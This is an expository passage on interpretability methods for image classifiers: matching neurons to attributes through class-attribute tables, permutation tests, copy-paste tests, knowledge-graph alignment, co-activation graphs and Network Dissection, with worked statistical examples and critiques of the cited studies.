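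Differences between images of the same class can break a tie between attributes without any new classes. A close-up of a zebra's muzzle shows black without stripes. If a neuron's activation is high for zebras seen from the side and near zero for the close-ups, the neuron probably doesn't respond to black alone. This comparison needs attribute labels for individual images, which class-level matching was meant to avoid, but only for the tied attributes and a few classes. With two tied attributes and 20 images from each of five classes, a person would make 200 judgements.

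### Matches that arise by chance

Even without ties, a search over many neurons and attributes will find some matches by accident. Suppose a network has 50 classes, a neuron is active for five of them, and an attribute belongs to five. If the two are unrelated, the neuron's classes amount to a random draw of five from 50. There are 2,118,760 such draws. A draw that shares exactly three classes with the attribute combines three of its five classes with two of the other 45, which is possible in 10 × 990 = 9,900 ways. Another 5 × 45 = 225 draws share four classes, and one draw shares all five:

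P(3 or more shared) = (9,900 + 225 + 1) / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.0048

Two sets of five that share three classes have seven classes between them, so their Jaccard index is 3/7 ≈ 0.43. With 2,048 neurons and 100 five-class attributes, the researcher has 204,800 pairs to test, so a probability of 0.0048 is less reassuring than it would be for a single pair.

| Shared classes | Jaccard index | Probability for one pair | Expected chance matches |
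|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | at least 0.43 | 0.0048 | about 980 |
| 4 or more | at least 0.67 | 0.00011 | about 22 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0000005 | 0.1 |

At the lowest threshold, a network whose neurons were unrelated to any of the attributes would still produce about 980 matches by chance. If the attributes were independent of one another, about 780 of the 2,048 neurons would get at least one label. A researcher who did not account for this might report that more than a third of the layer is interpretable.

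Raising the threshold to 0.67 would remove nearly all of the chance matches, but also some correct ones whose scores are low because the graph lacks triples. A single threshold can also require much stronger evidence for a larger attribute than for a smaller one. For example, a neuron with five classes can pass a threshold of 0.43 against an attribute with ten classes only if the attribute covers all five, which gives a score of 5/10 = 0.5. The probability of this happening by chance is about 0.00012, which is about 40 times lower than the probability of passing the same threshold by chance against an attribute with five classes.

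### Shuffling the table

Working out these probabilities by hand is impractical when columns differ in size and resemble one another. A permutation test estimates them by repeating the search on tables in which any link between neurons and attributes is accidental. The researcher first computes the best Jaccard index of every neuron with the real table. The next step is to shuffle the class names on the rows, so that the row for "zebra" might now hold the attributes of the lemon. The researcher repeats the whole search with the shuffled table and notes each neuron's best score again. After, say, 999 shuffles, each neuron has one real best score and 999 accidental ones:

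p = (1 + number of shuffles with a best score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 30 of the 999 shuffles equal or beat a neuron's real score, p is 31/1,000 = 0.031. Taking the best score in each shuffle corrects for testing many attributes per neuron, but not for testing many neurons. With a cut-off of p = 0.05, about 102 of 2,048 neurons would pass by chance. If 600 pass, about one in six may be accidental, but if 120 pass, most may be accidental.

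The shuffle should move whole rows of the table, so that each attribute keeps its number of classes and attributes that usually occur together, such as fur and paws, still do. Shuffling each column separately would give the same average number of chance matches, but it would treat fur and paws as independent attempts at a match. The best scores arising by chance would then tend to be too high, and some real matches would fail the test.

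A neuron can pass this test with the wrong label because related classes share many attributes. For example, a neuron that responds to grassland may be active for horses, cows, sheep and antelopes. These animals all have hooves, so "has hooves" scores higher for them than for almost any random set of four classes from a table that also contains cars and lemons. A stricter version of the test shuffles rows only within groups, so that mammals exchange attributes with other mammals and vehicles with other vehicles. "Has hooves" must then fit the neuron better than it would fit a random choice of mammals, which rules out a neuron that responds to mammals in general. The grassland neuron may still pass. If every mammal in the table has fur and nothing else does, shuffling within groups leaves the "fur" column unchanged, so every shuffle gives the same score for fur. This is the correct result,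 because the table cannot distinguish a fur neuron from a mammal neuron.

Shuffling also doesn't break ties. Without the crow, the invented classifier has nine classes, and there are 84 ways to choose three of them. The chance of a perfect score is therefore 1/84, or about 0.012, for both "striped" and "partly black".

Attributes with no visible sign offer another rough check. In Ozeki and Okatani's results, the best of 4,096 units separated smart animals from the rest with an overlap of 0.752. No unit detects intelligence in a photograph, so 0.752 is about what a search over that many units can achieve for an invisible attribute. The best unit for "spots" had an overlap of 0.742, which is hardly better, although spots are easy to see. By this standard, there is little reason to call any unit a spot detector, while the 0.363 for "stripes" is far below the baseline. The check works only for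 attributes that don't correlate with anything visible. "Plankton" would be useless as a baseline because it applies to whales, which are easy to tell from land animals.

### Pasting objects into photographs

A match that passes these checks still supports only the claim that the neuron is active for classes with the attribute. Researchers can test more than this by changing the images. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) instead labelled neurons by searching for logical combinations of image-region labels, then used the resulting neuron labels to construct "copy-paste" adversarial examples. The name distinguishes these images from ordinary adversarial examples, in which changes too small to notice alter the prediction.

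Mu and Andreas studied the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. A single weight connects each neuron in this layer to each class. The weights show which class a neuron contributes to most, and from the neuron's label one can guess what to paste into a picture to activate it. One neuron contributed to the class "clean room" and also detected ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

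The result is impressive because it would be hard to guess from the meaning of the words. It did not carry over to all the other networks tested, which suggests that the association was specific to this network. Some of the other examples did work on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, which were trained on the same photographs. Those networks have different neurons, so when all four misclassify an image, the cause may lie more in Places365 than in the labelled neuron. For example, if clean rooms in the photographs are usually white, many networks could learn that association.

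A changed prediction does not show that the labelled neuron caused the change on its own. Suppose "corridor" leads "clean room" by 3 points before the softmax. The igloo raises the neuron's activation by 4, and the neuron's weight for "clean room" is 0.5 higher than its weight for "corridor". This closes the gap by 4 × 0.5 = 2 points, so the prediction changes only if other neurons contribute more than the remaining 1 point. An igloo is also white, rounded and icy, so several neurons with different labels could respond to it. Mu and Andreas checked how sensitive their examples were to the size and position of the pasted piece. But they describe cases in which the method worked, which show that a label can lead to a successful attack but don't show how often this happens.

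A class-attribute table helps researchers plan such tests more systematically. The researcher finds two classes whose rows differ in one attribute, such as horse and zebra, and pastes striped cloth onto photographs of horses. If the neuron is correctly labelled "stripes", its activation should rise. If the network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the probability of "zebra" should rise too. Because covering part of a horse may by itself change the prediction, the researcher also makes a version of each photograph with plain cloth of the same size in the same place. The difference between the striped and plain versions, measured over many photographs, estimates the effect of the stripes.

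The choice of classes strongly affects the chance that a copy-paste attack succeeds. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) introduces SNAFUE, a method that finds these attacks without human involvement. It was effective between similar ImageNet classes, as earlier attacks had been. For dissimilar classes, the researchers chose ten kinds of clothing and ten classes related to traffic, and found attacks possible but harder. They could not tell whether this was a limitation of SNAFUE or of copy-paste attacks in general. Similarly, if a striped patch fails to make the network classify a fire engine as a zebra, that is weak evidence against the label "striped", because a fire engine also lacks a zebra's legs, mane and body, and stripes alone may not make up for them. A horse lacks little besides the stripes, so the patch is more likely to succeed. That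 success would show that stripes help the network choose between horses and zebras, but not that they would be enough on another background.

### Recognising classes the network has not seen

Generalized zero-shot learning tests labels in a different way, by asking whether they are useful for new classes. In zero-shot learning, a system trains on images of some classes, the seen classes, and then has to recognise images of others, the unseen classes, from a description such as a list of attributes. The ordinary version offers only the unseen classes as possible answers. The generalized version mixes images of both kinds and lets the system choose among all the classes, which is more realistic and usually harder, because a system tends to choose the classes it trained on. Researchers therefore usually report the harmonic mean of the accuracy on seen classes, s, and on unseen classes, u:

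H = 2su / (s + u)

A system with 80 percent accuracy on seen classes and 10 percent on unseen ones has an H of about 18 percent. If the accuracies are 60 and 40 percent instead, H is 48 percent, even though the plain average rises only from 45 to 50 percent.

Matched neurons can connect an image to a description. In an invented example, the seen classes are tiger and bee, the unseen classes are zebra and crow, and three neurons are labeled "striped", "has hooves" and "has wings". The system lists the labels of the neurons that an image activates, then chooses the class whose row in the table is most similar to that list.

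| Class | Attributes in the table | Similarity to {striped, hooves} | Similarity to {striped, wings} |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger (seen) | striped | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| bee (seen) | striped, wings | 1/3 | 1 |
| zebra (unseen) | striped, hooves | 1 | 1/3 |
| crow (unseen) | wings | 0 | 1/2 |

A photograph of a zebra activates the neurons for stripes and hooves, and the system correctly answers "zebra" without having trained on zebras. If the neuron labelled "striped" really responds to black areas, a photograph of a crow activates it along with the neuron for wings, so the system answers "bee". This mistake reveals the wrong label. The seen classes alone could not reveal it, because tigers and bees are both striped and partly black. In ordinary zero-shot learning, with only zebra and crow to choose from, the system would have answered "crow" and the wrong label would have gone unnoticed. Even the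 generalized test would have missed it if the unseen classes had been zebra and skunk, because both animals have stripes and black fur.

In a real experiment, a single accuracy figure reflects the combined effects of all the labels, the table and the rule for choosing a class. Researchers can check the labels' contribution by shuffling them among the neurons and running the test again. If accuracy hardly drops, the system did not depend on the labels being right. Some methods work in the other direction, setting the weights for a new class from the neurons that match its attributes, and they need the same check.

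A network can also do well on new classes without any labels. Ozeki and Okatani ran an ordinary zero-shot test with 40 known and ten unknown animals, using all 4,096 responses of the last hidden layer. They connected these responses to the unknown animals through human judgements of how similar each unknown animal is to each known one. They reached 62.4 percent, compared with 46.94 percent for the best comparable earlier method and 10 percent for guessing. They warn that the comparison may be unfair because the earlier methods used hand-designed image features. Also, 17 of the 50 animals are ImageNet classes, so the network may have trained on some of the animals that the test treats as unknown. Even if it hadn't, the result would show only that the layer as a whole distinguishes new animals well, which doesn't support the label of any single unit.

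### From class attributes to image descriptions

In the rest of *Harnessing Knowledge Graphs for Explainable AI*, Ismaeil applies knowledge graphs to two further problems. The first is explaining knowledge graph embeddings, which represent each entity in a graph as a list of numbers, so that similar entities get similar lists. The numbers have no readable meaning, so in *FeaBI* Ismaeil and colleagues select the facts in the graph that matter most for a given embedding and use them to build a readable substitute. The second is explaining how similar two entities are, for which the thesis describes an interactive tool that computes the similarity and displays an explanation. Mai, Ismaeil and colleagues (2023) present a demonstration with the same purpose in *Look beyond the Surface*.

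The other problem, which is closer to neuron labelling, is finding patterns that influence a classifier's decisions. The thesis does this by combining knowledge graphs with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. Ismaeil uses these patterns to analyse errors and detect bias. For this work, the thesis develops a way to generate image descriptions that cover the background, the relations between objects and the surroundings.

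Such descriptions could supply information that a class-attribute table lacks. If they include dry grass for some zebra photographs but not others, a researcher can compare the activation of a "striped" neuron in the two groups. They could also identify the close-ups of muzzles that separate black from striped, without anyone sorting the photographs by hand. But a generated description can be incomplete or wrong, and a model that has learned that zebras have stripes may include them in its description of a close-up that shows none. The researcher would have to check a sample of the descriptions against the photographs, particularly photographs that lack an attribute their class normally has.

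## Matching by turning the network into a graph

Class-level matching uses the knowledge graph only to fill in a table, then compares each neuron with one attribute at a time. Some researchers instead keep the knowledge graph as a graph and turn the network into a second one, whose nodes are features and output classes. They then look for nodes in the two graphs that mean the same thing. This task is called entity alignment and is usually used to merge databases, for example by matching the nodes for Paris in an English and a French knowledge graph. In neuron labelling, researchers hope it will match each feature with the concept it responds to.

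### One graph from ConceptNet and one from VGG-16

Liu and colleagues tried this with ConceptNet and VGG-16. Their knowledge graph starts from the ConceptNet nodes for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They added 62 categories that are in COCO, another photograph collection, but not in ImageNet. Then they added nodes one step away from these along a single relation, once with IsA and once with HasA.

In the network's graph, the nodes are the output classes and the features of the flatten layer. This layer lists the output of VGG-16's last convolutional block, which has 512 channels of 7 by 7 values, as one row of 25,088 numbers. Each feature is therefore a single position in a channel, and the 49 positions of one channel can get different labels.

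Liu and colleagues connected features to classes by running ImageNet's training images through the network and computing the Pearson correlation between features and class outputs. This correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when two quantities rise and fall together linearly. They averaged it over the images of each class and ignored negative values. With 1,000 classes, there are about 25 million averages, far more than the number of edges in the knowledge graph. Because alignment needs two graphs of similar structure, they kept only the strongest correlations, which for the IsA graph meant at most 289,944 edges, or about 1.2 percent.

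The network's graph also has edges taken from ConceptNet. Before adding any features, Liu and colleagues connected two output classes wherever ConceptNet connects the classes with the same names. They did this to help the alignment get started, but it makes their main test harder to interpret.

### How the alignment produces a label

The alignment program, GCN-Align, gives every node in both graphs a position, which is a list of 200 numbers. It is a graph convolutional network, so it computes a node's position partly from those of its neighbours. It uses only the edges, not the nodes' names. Liu and colleagues trained it on 900 of the 1,000 class pairs, adjusting the positions until the two nodes in each pair, such as the classifier's "zebra" and ConceptNet's "zebra", were close together. The training pairs can't include features, because nobody knows which concepts they match. Features get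 their positions through their edges, and each feature takes the label of the nearest node in the knowledge graph.

A simplified example with two numbers per position shows why this could work. Suppose training has put both zebra nodes at (0, 0), both tigers at (2, 0), both bees at (1, 3), both bicycles at (5, 0) and both cars at (10, 0). Every other node is at the average of its classes' positions.

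| Node | Classes it has edges to | Position |
|---|---|---|
| "stripe" | zebra, tiger, bee | (1, 1) |
| "four legs" | zebra, tiger | (1, 0) |
| "handlebar" | bicycle | (5, 0) |
| feature A | zebra, tiger, bee | (1, 1) |
| feature B | zebra, car | (5, 0) |

Feature A gets the label "stripe" because its node and the "stripe" node have the same classes as neighbours. To this extent, alignment is another form of class-level matching and supports the same claim, that the feature is active for classes with the attribute.

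Feature B responds to zebras and cars, and its average position coincides with that of "handlebar", though the two share no class. Class-level matching would give this pair a Jaccard index of 0. Feature B's highest index would be 1/3, with "four legs", so it would get no label at a threshold of 0.5. An exact coincidence is unlikely when each position has 200 numbers instead of two. But some node is always the nearest, however far away, so even a feature that fits none of the concepts gets a label.

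### What Hit@1 measures

Liu and colleagues tested the alignment on the 100 class pairs they had held back. They measured Hit@1, the share of these classes in the network's graph whose nearest knowledge-graph node is the class of the same name. They compared three ways of choosing the edges, adding a tenth of the edges at a time.

| Variant | Rule | Hit@1 with the IsA graph |
|---|---|---|
| TOTAL | equal totals in the two graphs, whatever the number per class | 43% with a tenth of the edges, under 10% beyond four tenths |
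| KGtoCNN | each ConceptNet class gets as many edges as its partner in the network | more stable than TOTAL |
| CNNtoKG | each network class gets as many edges as its partner in ConceptNet | similar to KGtoCNN |

Scores on the HasA graph were slightly lower but followed a similar pattern. According to Liu and colleagues, 43 percent is about average for GCN-Align. It is also far better than random guessing, which would be right less than 0.1 percent of the time even in the smaller HasA graph.

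However, a good score doesn't require informative features. Suppose ConceptNet links a held-back class to three other classes. Liu and colleagues copied these links into the network's graph, and training has already brought the three classes close to their partners. The held-back class can then land near its own partner even if all its edges to features are random. It is unknown how much of the 43 percent comes from the copied links. Repeating the alignment with an untrained VGG-16, or with the features shuffled among the classes, would give an estimate. If Hit@1 stayed near 43 percent, the features would have contributed almost nothing.

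Even without the copied links, Hit@1 would measure only whether the network's "zebra" class is matched to "zebra" in the knowledge graph. It can't show whether a feature near "stripe" responds to stripes, which we need to know to label neurons.

### Checking the features on one photograph

Liu and colleagues propose another measure for the features, the Hit@k-nns chart. They take a photograph and its correct label, find the k features nearest to that label's node in the knowledge graph, and count how many of them are active on the photograph. If the features near "truck" detect trucks or parts of trucks, most of them should be active when the photograph shows a truck.

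Their example is a COCO photograph of a person and a truck, neither of which is an ImageNet class. They used the KGtoCNN variant with half of the edges and counted every activation above zero, for k up to 200. In the IsA graph, a high proportion of the features near "person" were active. The feature nearest to "truck" was active too, but the proportion of active features fell as k grew. The HasA graph did much worse on both labels.

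These proportions are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 25,088 features are active on the photograph overall. If 60 percent are, then about 60 percent of any 200 features will be active, including those near "banana". Charts for labels that don't apply to the photograph would provide a comparison, and the test would need many more photographs than one.

Liu and colleagues also looked at small regions of the space. In the IsA graph, the nodes for "screen", "monitor" and "television" lie close together, and the nearby features highlight screens in the photographs that activate them most. This is encouraging, but the labels name objects, not attributes. The HasA graph should supply parts, yet if all 1,062 class names are among its 1,263 nodes, only about 200 are left for anything else. Liu and colleagues mention another limitation, which is that one feature may detect a monitor's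 screen in one image and a window frame in another. Such a feature still has only one position, which may be near neither concept, as with feature B.

### Linking neurons that are active together

Horta's 2023 thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis*, represents the network as a co-activation graph. The nodes are the neurons in the chosen layers, including the output classes, and an edge joins two neurons that tend to be active on the same images. In convolutional layers, each channel counts as one neuron, and its activation is the channel's mean.

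The weight of an edge is the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw values and so doesn't assume a straight-line relationship. Suppose five images activate a neuron at 9, 6, 4, 1 and 0, while the output for "zebra" is 0.90, 0.95, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.05. The neuron ranks the images 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the output ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four ranks differ by one, so the squared differences, d², add up to 4:

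ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

Horta keeps only correlations above 0.3, because many graph algorithms can't handle negative weights and a higher threshold would have cut some classes off from the rest of the graph. For MobileNetV2, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes of photographs, this left 184,144 edges among 4,012 nodes, about 2 percent of all possible pairs.

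An edge doesn't mean that one neuron influences the other, since a dry-grass neuron could also have an edge to "zebra". Horta therefore tested whether the graph matches the network's behaviour, using small classifiers of clothing and handwritten digits. For each class, Horta picked the neurons in a fully connected layer that correlated most strongly with it and switched them on artificially. For clothing, seven neurons were enough to produce the expected prediction for every class. For digits, this worked 80 percent of the time. The network also tended to confuse classes that shared many neighbours in the graph, with a correlation of 0.50 for digits and 0.66 for clothing.

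Horta also used an algorithm that finds densely connected groups of nodes. It put CIFAR-10's vehicles in one group and its animals in two others. Horta then ran the kind of control that the VGG-16 alignment lacked, repeating the analysis with an untrained network. This time, every group mixed animals with vehicles, so the grouping depends on what the network learned.

Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues then built whole class hierarchies from such graphs in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*. They gave each class a position based on its edges, merged nearby classes into clusters step by step, and matched WordNet categories such as "dog" and "mammal" to the clusters. According to Horta's thesis, the best hierarchies had an F-score, a combination of precision and recall, of 0.50 when compared with WordNet. An untrained VGG-16 provided a low baseline.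 The procedure can also match a category to a cluster that fits it badly, as in the hierarchy from the trained VGG-16, which placed "plant" under "amphibian".

### Predicting the attributes of a bird

To bring in attributes, Horta added photographs to the graph. They come from CUB200, a set of 11,788 images of 200 bird species. The neurons come from a VGG-16 that identifies the species with 86 percent accuracy. A photograph has an edge to each neuron it activates unusually strongly compared with that neuron's average. Training photographs also have edges to their attributes: the primary colour, the colours of the underparts, upperparts and nape, and the shape of the bill. A new photograph has edges only to neurons, so predicting its attributes means predicting missing edges, which is called link prediction.

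The prediction uses random walks. A walk starts at the new photograph and might pass through a neuron to a training photograph that activates the same neuron, and from there to "blue". The more often such walks reach an attribute, the more likely the missing edge. Common attributes have an advantage, since the dataset has 1,443 birds whose primary colour is brown and only 27 whose primary colour is pink. Horta therefore divides the score by the attribute's general popularity:

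score = visits to the attribute in walks from this photograph / visits to it in walks from anywhere

If "brown" receives 2 percent of the visits from this photograph and 4 percent in general, it scores 0.5. If "pink" receives 0.2 percent and 0.05 percent, it scores 4, so the method predicts "pink".

Horta tested this as a choice between two values at a time. Average accuracy over all pairs was 81.4 percent for primary colour and 81.5 percent for the nape. For the other three attributes, the thesis also gives examples of easy and hard pairs.

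| Attribute | Average | An easy pair | A hard pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| underparts colour | 83.4% | pink or white, 99% | purple or pink, 45% |
| upperparts colour | 82.5% | purple or black, 99% | purple or pink, 55% |
| bill shape | 77.4% | hooked or all-purpose, 95% | curved or hooked, 58% |

These figures may overstate how well the method recognises colours. When the choice for primary colour is brown or pink, always answering "brown" would be right for 1,443 of 1,470 birds, or 98 percent. The 99 percent for pink and white underparts could result from a similar imbalance. Averaging the separate accuracies for pink and white birds would show whether the method recognises both.

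The network wasn't given attributes in training, so the results suggest that its neurons carry information about colour and bill shape. But they don't label any single neuron, because each prediction combines many neurons. The method also needs attribute annotations for individual photographs, which class-attribute tables were meant to avoid. Giving each training photograph the attributes of its species would remove this need, but would create some false edges for birds with atypical plumage.

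### Explanations for mistakes

Horta uses the predicted attributes to explain misclassifications in words. In one case, the network mistook a black-footed albatross for a blue jay. WhatBird, a knowledge base on bird species, gives different values for the two species on all five attributes, so each attribute is a possible cause. Horta accepts an attribute as a cause if link prediction assigns the photograph the blue jay's value.

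| Attribute | Albatross | Blue jay | Predicted for the photograph | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bill shape | hooked | all-purpose | hooked | no |
| primary colour | brown | blue | blue | yes |
| underparts colour | brown | white | white | yes |
| upperparts colour | brown | blue | blue | yes |
| nape colour | brown | blue | brown | no |

A template then turns the accepted rows into a factual and a counterfactual explanation. The factual explanation is that the network predicted "blue jay" because it detected a blue primary colour, blue upperparts and white underparts where brown was expected. The counterfactual explanation is that the network would more likely have predicted "albatross" if all three had been brown.

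Horta compared the explanations with the photographs and found that the named colours were visible. This supports the predicted attributes, but not the claim that the colours caused the mistake. The cause could be something outside the list of five, such as the background or the bird's posture. Link prediction also has to choose between the values of the two species, so a grey bird would be labelled either blue or brown.

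Changing the colour in the photograph and running the network again would test the counterfactual. Horta reports preliminary experiments of this kind with image-generating networks. The edits affected the misclassifications, but less than expected, possibly because the generated images had poor resolution. Newer image generators are much better at such edits, so the experiment is worth repeating.

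### Relations between concepts

A network might have separate neurons for wheels and bicycles, but labelling them would not show whether it has learned that wheels are part of bicycles. In *Towards Understanding Deep Representations in CNN* (2024), Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo looked for such relations in a ResNet-152. They labelled the filters of the last convolutional layer with Network Dissection, which compares a filter's active area with regions that people have outlined in images. The labels covered 162 different concepts. They took the labels of the ten most active filters for each image, and the ten that best separated each class from the others.

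They then searched CSKG, a graph that combines ConceptNet with six other sources, for direct edges between any two of the ten labels, and treated each edge as a candidate relation. They checked the candidates using Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have marked objects and the relations between them. For example, to check "wheel is part of a bicycle", they ran images of this relation through the network. If the filters for "wheel" and "bicycle" were both among the ten most active, they concluded that the network had probably learned the relation. The percentages below cover relations that passed this check more than once.

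| Dataset | Candidates from single images | Confirmed | Candidates from whole classes | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action40 (40 everyday actions) | 2,495 | 9% | 339 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,176 | 3% | 137 | 2% |

The check eliminates most candidates, but it tests only whether the network detects both objects. An image of a wheel on a bicycle would also confirm "bicycle is part of a wheel" if that were a candidate. Photographs of a person riding a bicycle and of a person standing beside one probably activate the same two filters. Testing the relation itself would require images of the same objects in different arrangements, such as a bicycle with its wheels on and a bicycle with its wheels lying next to it. Visual Genome is one of the sources of CSKG, so the candidates and the check are not fully independent.

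*Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules* (Ferreira dos Santos, 2025) gives examples of these problems. For a photograph of people applauding, only three of 30 candidate relations remained: "person has a hand", "arm is part of a person" and "arm is part of a chair". The last relation probably passed because "arm" can mean either a body part or part of a chair. For a photograph of someone smoking, the ten most active filters included those for "hand" and "person", but also "dog", "bathtub" and "airplane". Selecting the ten most active filters always returns ten, even if only two have labels that fit the picture.

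Wording also affects the percentages, so a low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned little. The class "watching TV" had no confirmed relation at class level, and Ferreira dos Santos suspects this is because one source uses "tvmonitor" and another "monitor".

### Graphs compared with class-attribute tables

The main advantage of a graph is that it can use indirect connections. If the triple for the bee's stripes is missing, a table has only a blank, but a graph may still link the bee to "insect" or "wasp", and a graph convolutional network that draws on neighbours of neighbours could move the bee closer to "stripe". A graph can also include classes the network wasn't trained on, as with "truck" and "person", and co-activation graphs connect neurons across layers, which a table can't represent.

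Indirect connections don't always help. Without the bee's triple, "stripe" in the simplified example moves to (1, 0), where "four legs" is. Feature A is then equally far from both, just as it would have a Jaccard index of 2/3 with both in a table. Such ties are easier to miss in an alignment, because a researcher who reports only the nearest node won't see that another is equally close. A false triple also affects only one attribute in a table, but in a graph it shifts the positions of several nodes and can change labels elsewhere.

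Liu and colleagues' procedure could reject poor labels if it had a maximum distance. A researcher can set one with a permutation test, shuffling the edges between features and classes instead of the rows of a table, and keep only labels that are closer to their features than nearly all of the labels matched after shuffling. This takes longer than with a table because the researcher has to retrain GCN-Align after each shuffle. A quicker check is to compute the Jaccard index for every label from the alignment. "Handlebar" would score 0 for feature B, while a label matched through indirect connections might score low but above 0, and those are the labels worth testing on new images.

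## Matching neurons to labelled regions of images

The methods described so far compare a neuron with whole classes or whole photographs, so they can't show where in a photograph the neuron is active. A neuron that responds to dry grass and one that responds to stripes may both be active for photographs of zebras. Researchers can tell them apart if someone has outlined the zebra and the grass. Suppose the zebra covers 40 of a photograph's 100 squares, grass covers 50 and sky ten. A neuron is active on ten squares, nine on the grass and one on the zebra. Its intersection over union (IoU), the Jaccard index for areas, is 1/49 ≈ 0.02 with the zebra and 9/51 ≈ 0.18 with the grass, so "grass" is the better label.

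### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) turned this comparison into a general method. They first built Broden, a dataset that merges five collections of labelled images and covers 1,197 concepts. The category counts below add up to more than 1,197, probably because some words belong to two categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Area that a label covers |
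|---|---|---|---|
| scene | 468 | 38 | whole image |
| object | 584 | 491 | outlined region |
| part | 234 | 854 | outlined region |
| material | 32 | 1,703 | outlined region |
| texture | 47 | 140 | whole image |
| colour | 11 | 59,250 | single pixels, named by a program |

One pixel can have several labels. If a collection marks a region as "left front cat leg" and the cat is black, the region's pixels count as "cat", "leg" and "black". The set of pixels labelled with a concept is that concept's mask.

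To score a neuron, Bau and colleagues run all the images through the network and record the neuron's activation maps. They find the value that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in all images, and count it as active only above that value. A map in a late layer may have just 13 by 13 values, so they enlarge it to the size of the mask by interpolation. They then compare the neuron's active area M with the mask L of each concept:

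IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The sums run over all images with at least one label from the concept's category. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest IoU, if that score is above 0.04.

This procedure loses much of its advantage for textures. The mask of a chequered picture covers the whole picture, so the score can't show whether the neuron is active on the squares or on something beside them.

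### What a score of 0.04 means

The activation threshold keeps all the scores low, so a cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it seems. Suppose the images contain a million pixels, wheels cover 10,000 of them, and a neuron is active on 0.5 percent of all the pixels, or 5,000.

| Active pixels on wheels | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 100% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 20% | 10% |
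| 577 | 0.04 | 12% | 6% |
| 50 (expected by chance) | 0.003 | 1% | 0.5% |

A neuron at the cut-off overlaps with wheels more than eleven times as much as chance would predict, so the match is probably not an accident. But 88 percent of the neuron's active area lies outside wheels, so "wheel" is a poor description of what it does, even though it is the best label in Broden.

The threshold also limits the scores of common concepts. If a concept covers a share s of the pixels and s is more than 0.5 percent, the IoU can't exceed 0.005/s, even if the neuron is never active outside the concept. Eleven colour names divide all the pixels among them, so the average colour covers 9 percent and can score at most about 0.055. A colour that covers more than 12.5 percent can't reach 0.04. These limits can be somewhat higher if the neuron is unusually active on the images that count for that category, but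 common colours remain at a disadvantage against small objects.

Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of labelled neurons but not the ranking of the networks they compare. Their method is therefore safer for comparing networks than for estimating what share of a network's neurons is interpretable.

### Colours in early layers, objects in later ones

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, give a breakdown by layer for AlexNet. It counts neurons that people could describe, which is different from passing the cut-off of 0.04. Raters looked at the image patches that most activated each neuron and wrote a short phrase, and other raters confirmed or rejected it. These are the confirmed descriptions for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes:

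| Type | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| all types | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Colours and textures make up nearly all of the first layer's descriptions, and objects make up 59 percent of the last layer's. A search for "red" or "striped" should therefore include early layers, and a search for wheels can start later.

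For the layer 5 neurons that raters could describe, raters accepted 71 percent of Network Dissection's labels and 91 percent of the labels people wrote. The difference is largest for textures, at 39 and 96 percent. In layer 1, raters accepted only 37 percent of Network Dissection's labels. The method is thus least reliable for textures, which include attributes such as "striped". The summary on the *Network Dissection* project page lists only "a color" among the concepts the method finds in layer 5, where people described 12 colour neurons. The low ceiling for common colours may partly explain this.

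Some of the rejected labels are close to the human ones. The method labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where people chose "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people saw windows. In such cases the mask shows where the neuron is active, but several descriptions fit that region. Outlines that separate a zebra from the grass can't separate properties that cover the same pixels, such as stripes and fur.

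### Are single neurons special?

Bau and colleagues also tested whether random mixtures of neurons would match concepts just as well. They replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures, using a rotation that preserves all the information in the layer. The number of different concepts with a match fell by 80 percent. Zhou, Bau and colleagues then retrained the later layers and got almost the same accuracy with the mixtures (51.7 percent) as with the original neurons (51.9 percent). So the labels reflect something about individual neurons, but the network doesn't need neurons with readable labels to classify well.

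A network's training affects the labels its neurons receive. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect given that its input contained no colour. Retraining an object classifier on scenes changed the labels of about 46 percent of the neurons in its last convolutional layer. One of these neurons detected white dogs before retraining and waterfalls afterwards. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that the old and new concepts often share colours, textures or shapes. The dog neuron may therefore have responded mainly to something white and textured all along, and its object label may have reflected the available images more than the neuron itself.

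### Masks for categories that nobody outlined

A neuron can also respond to a category wider than any that people have labelled. The conference version of *Network Dissection* gives a neuron in GoogLeNet the label "dog" with an IoU of 0.152, although the neuron is also active on horses. "Animal" might fit better, but the method can only assign that label if there is a mask for animals.

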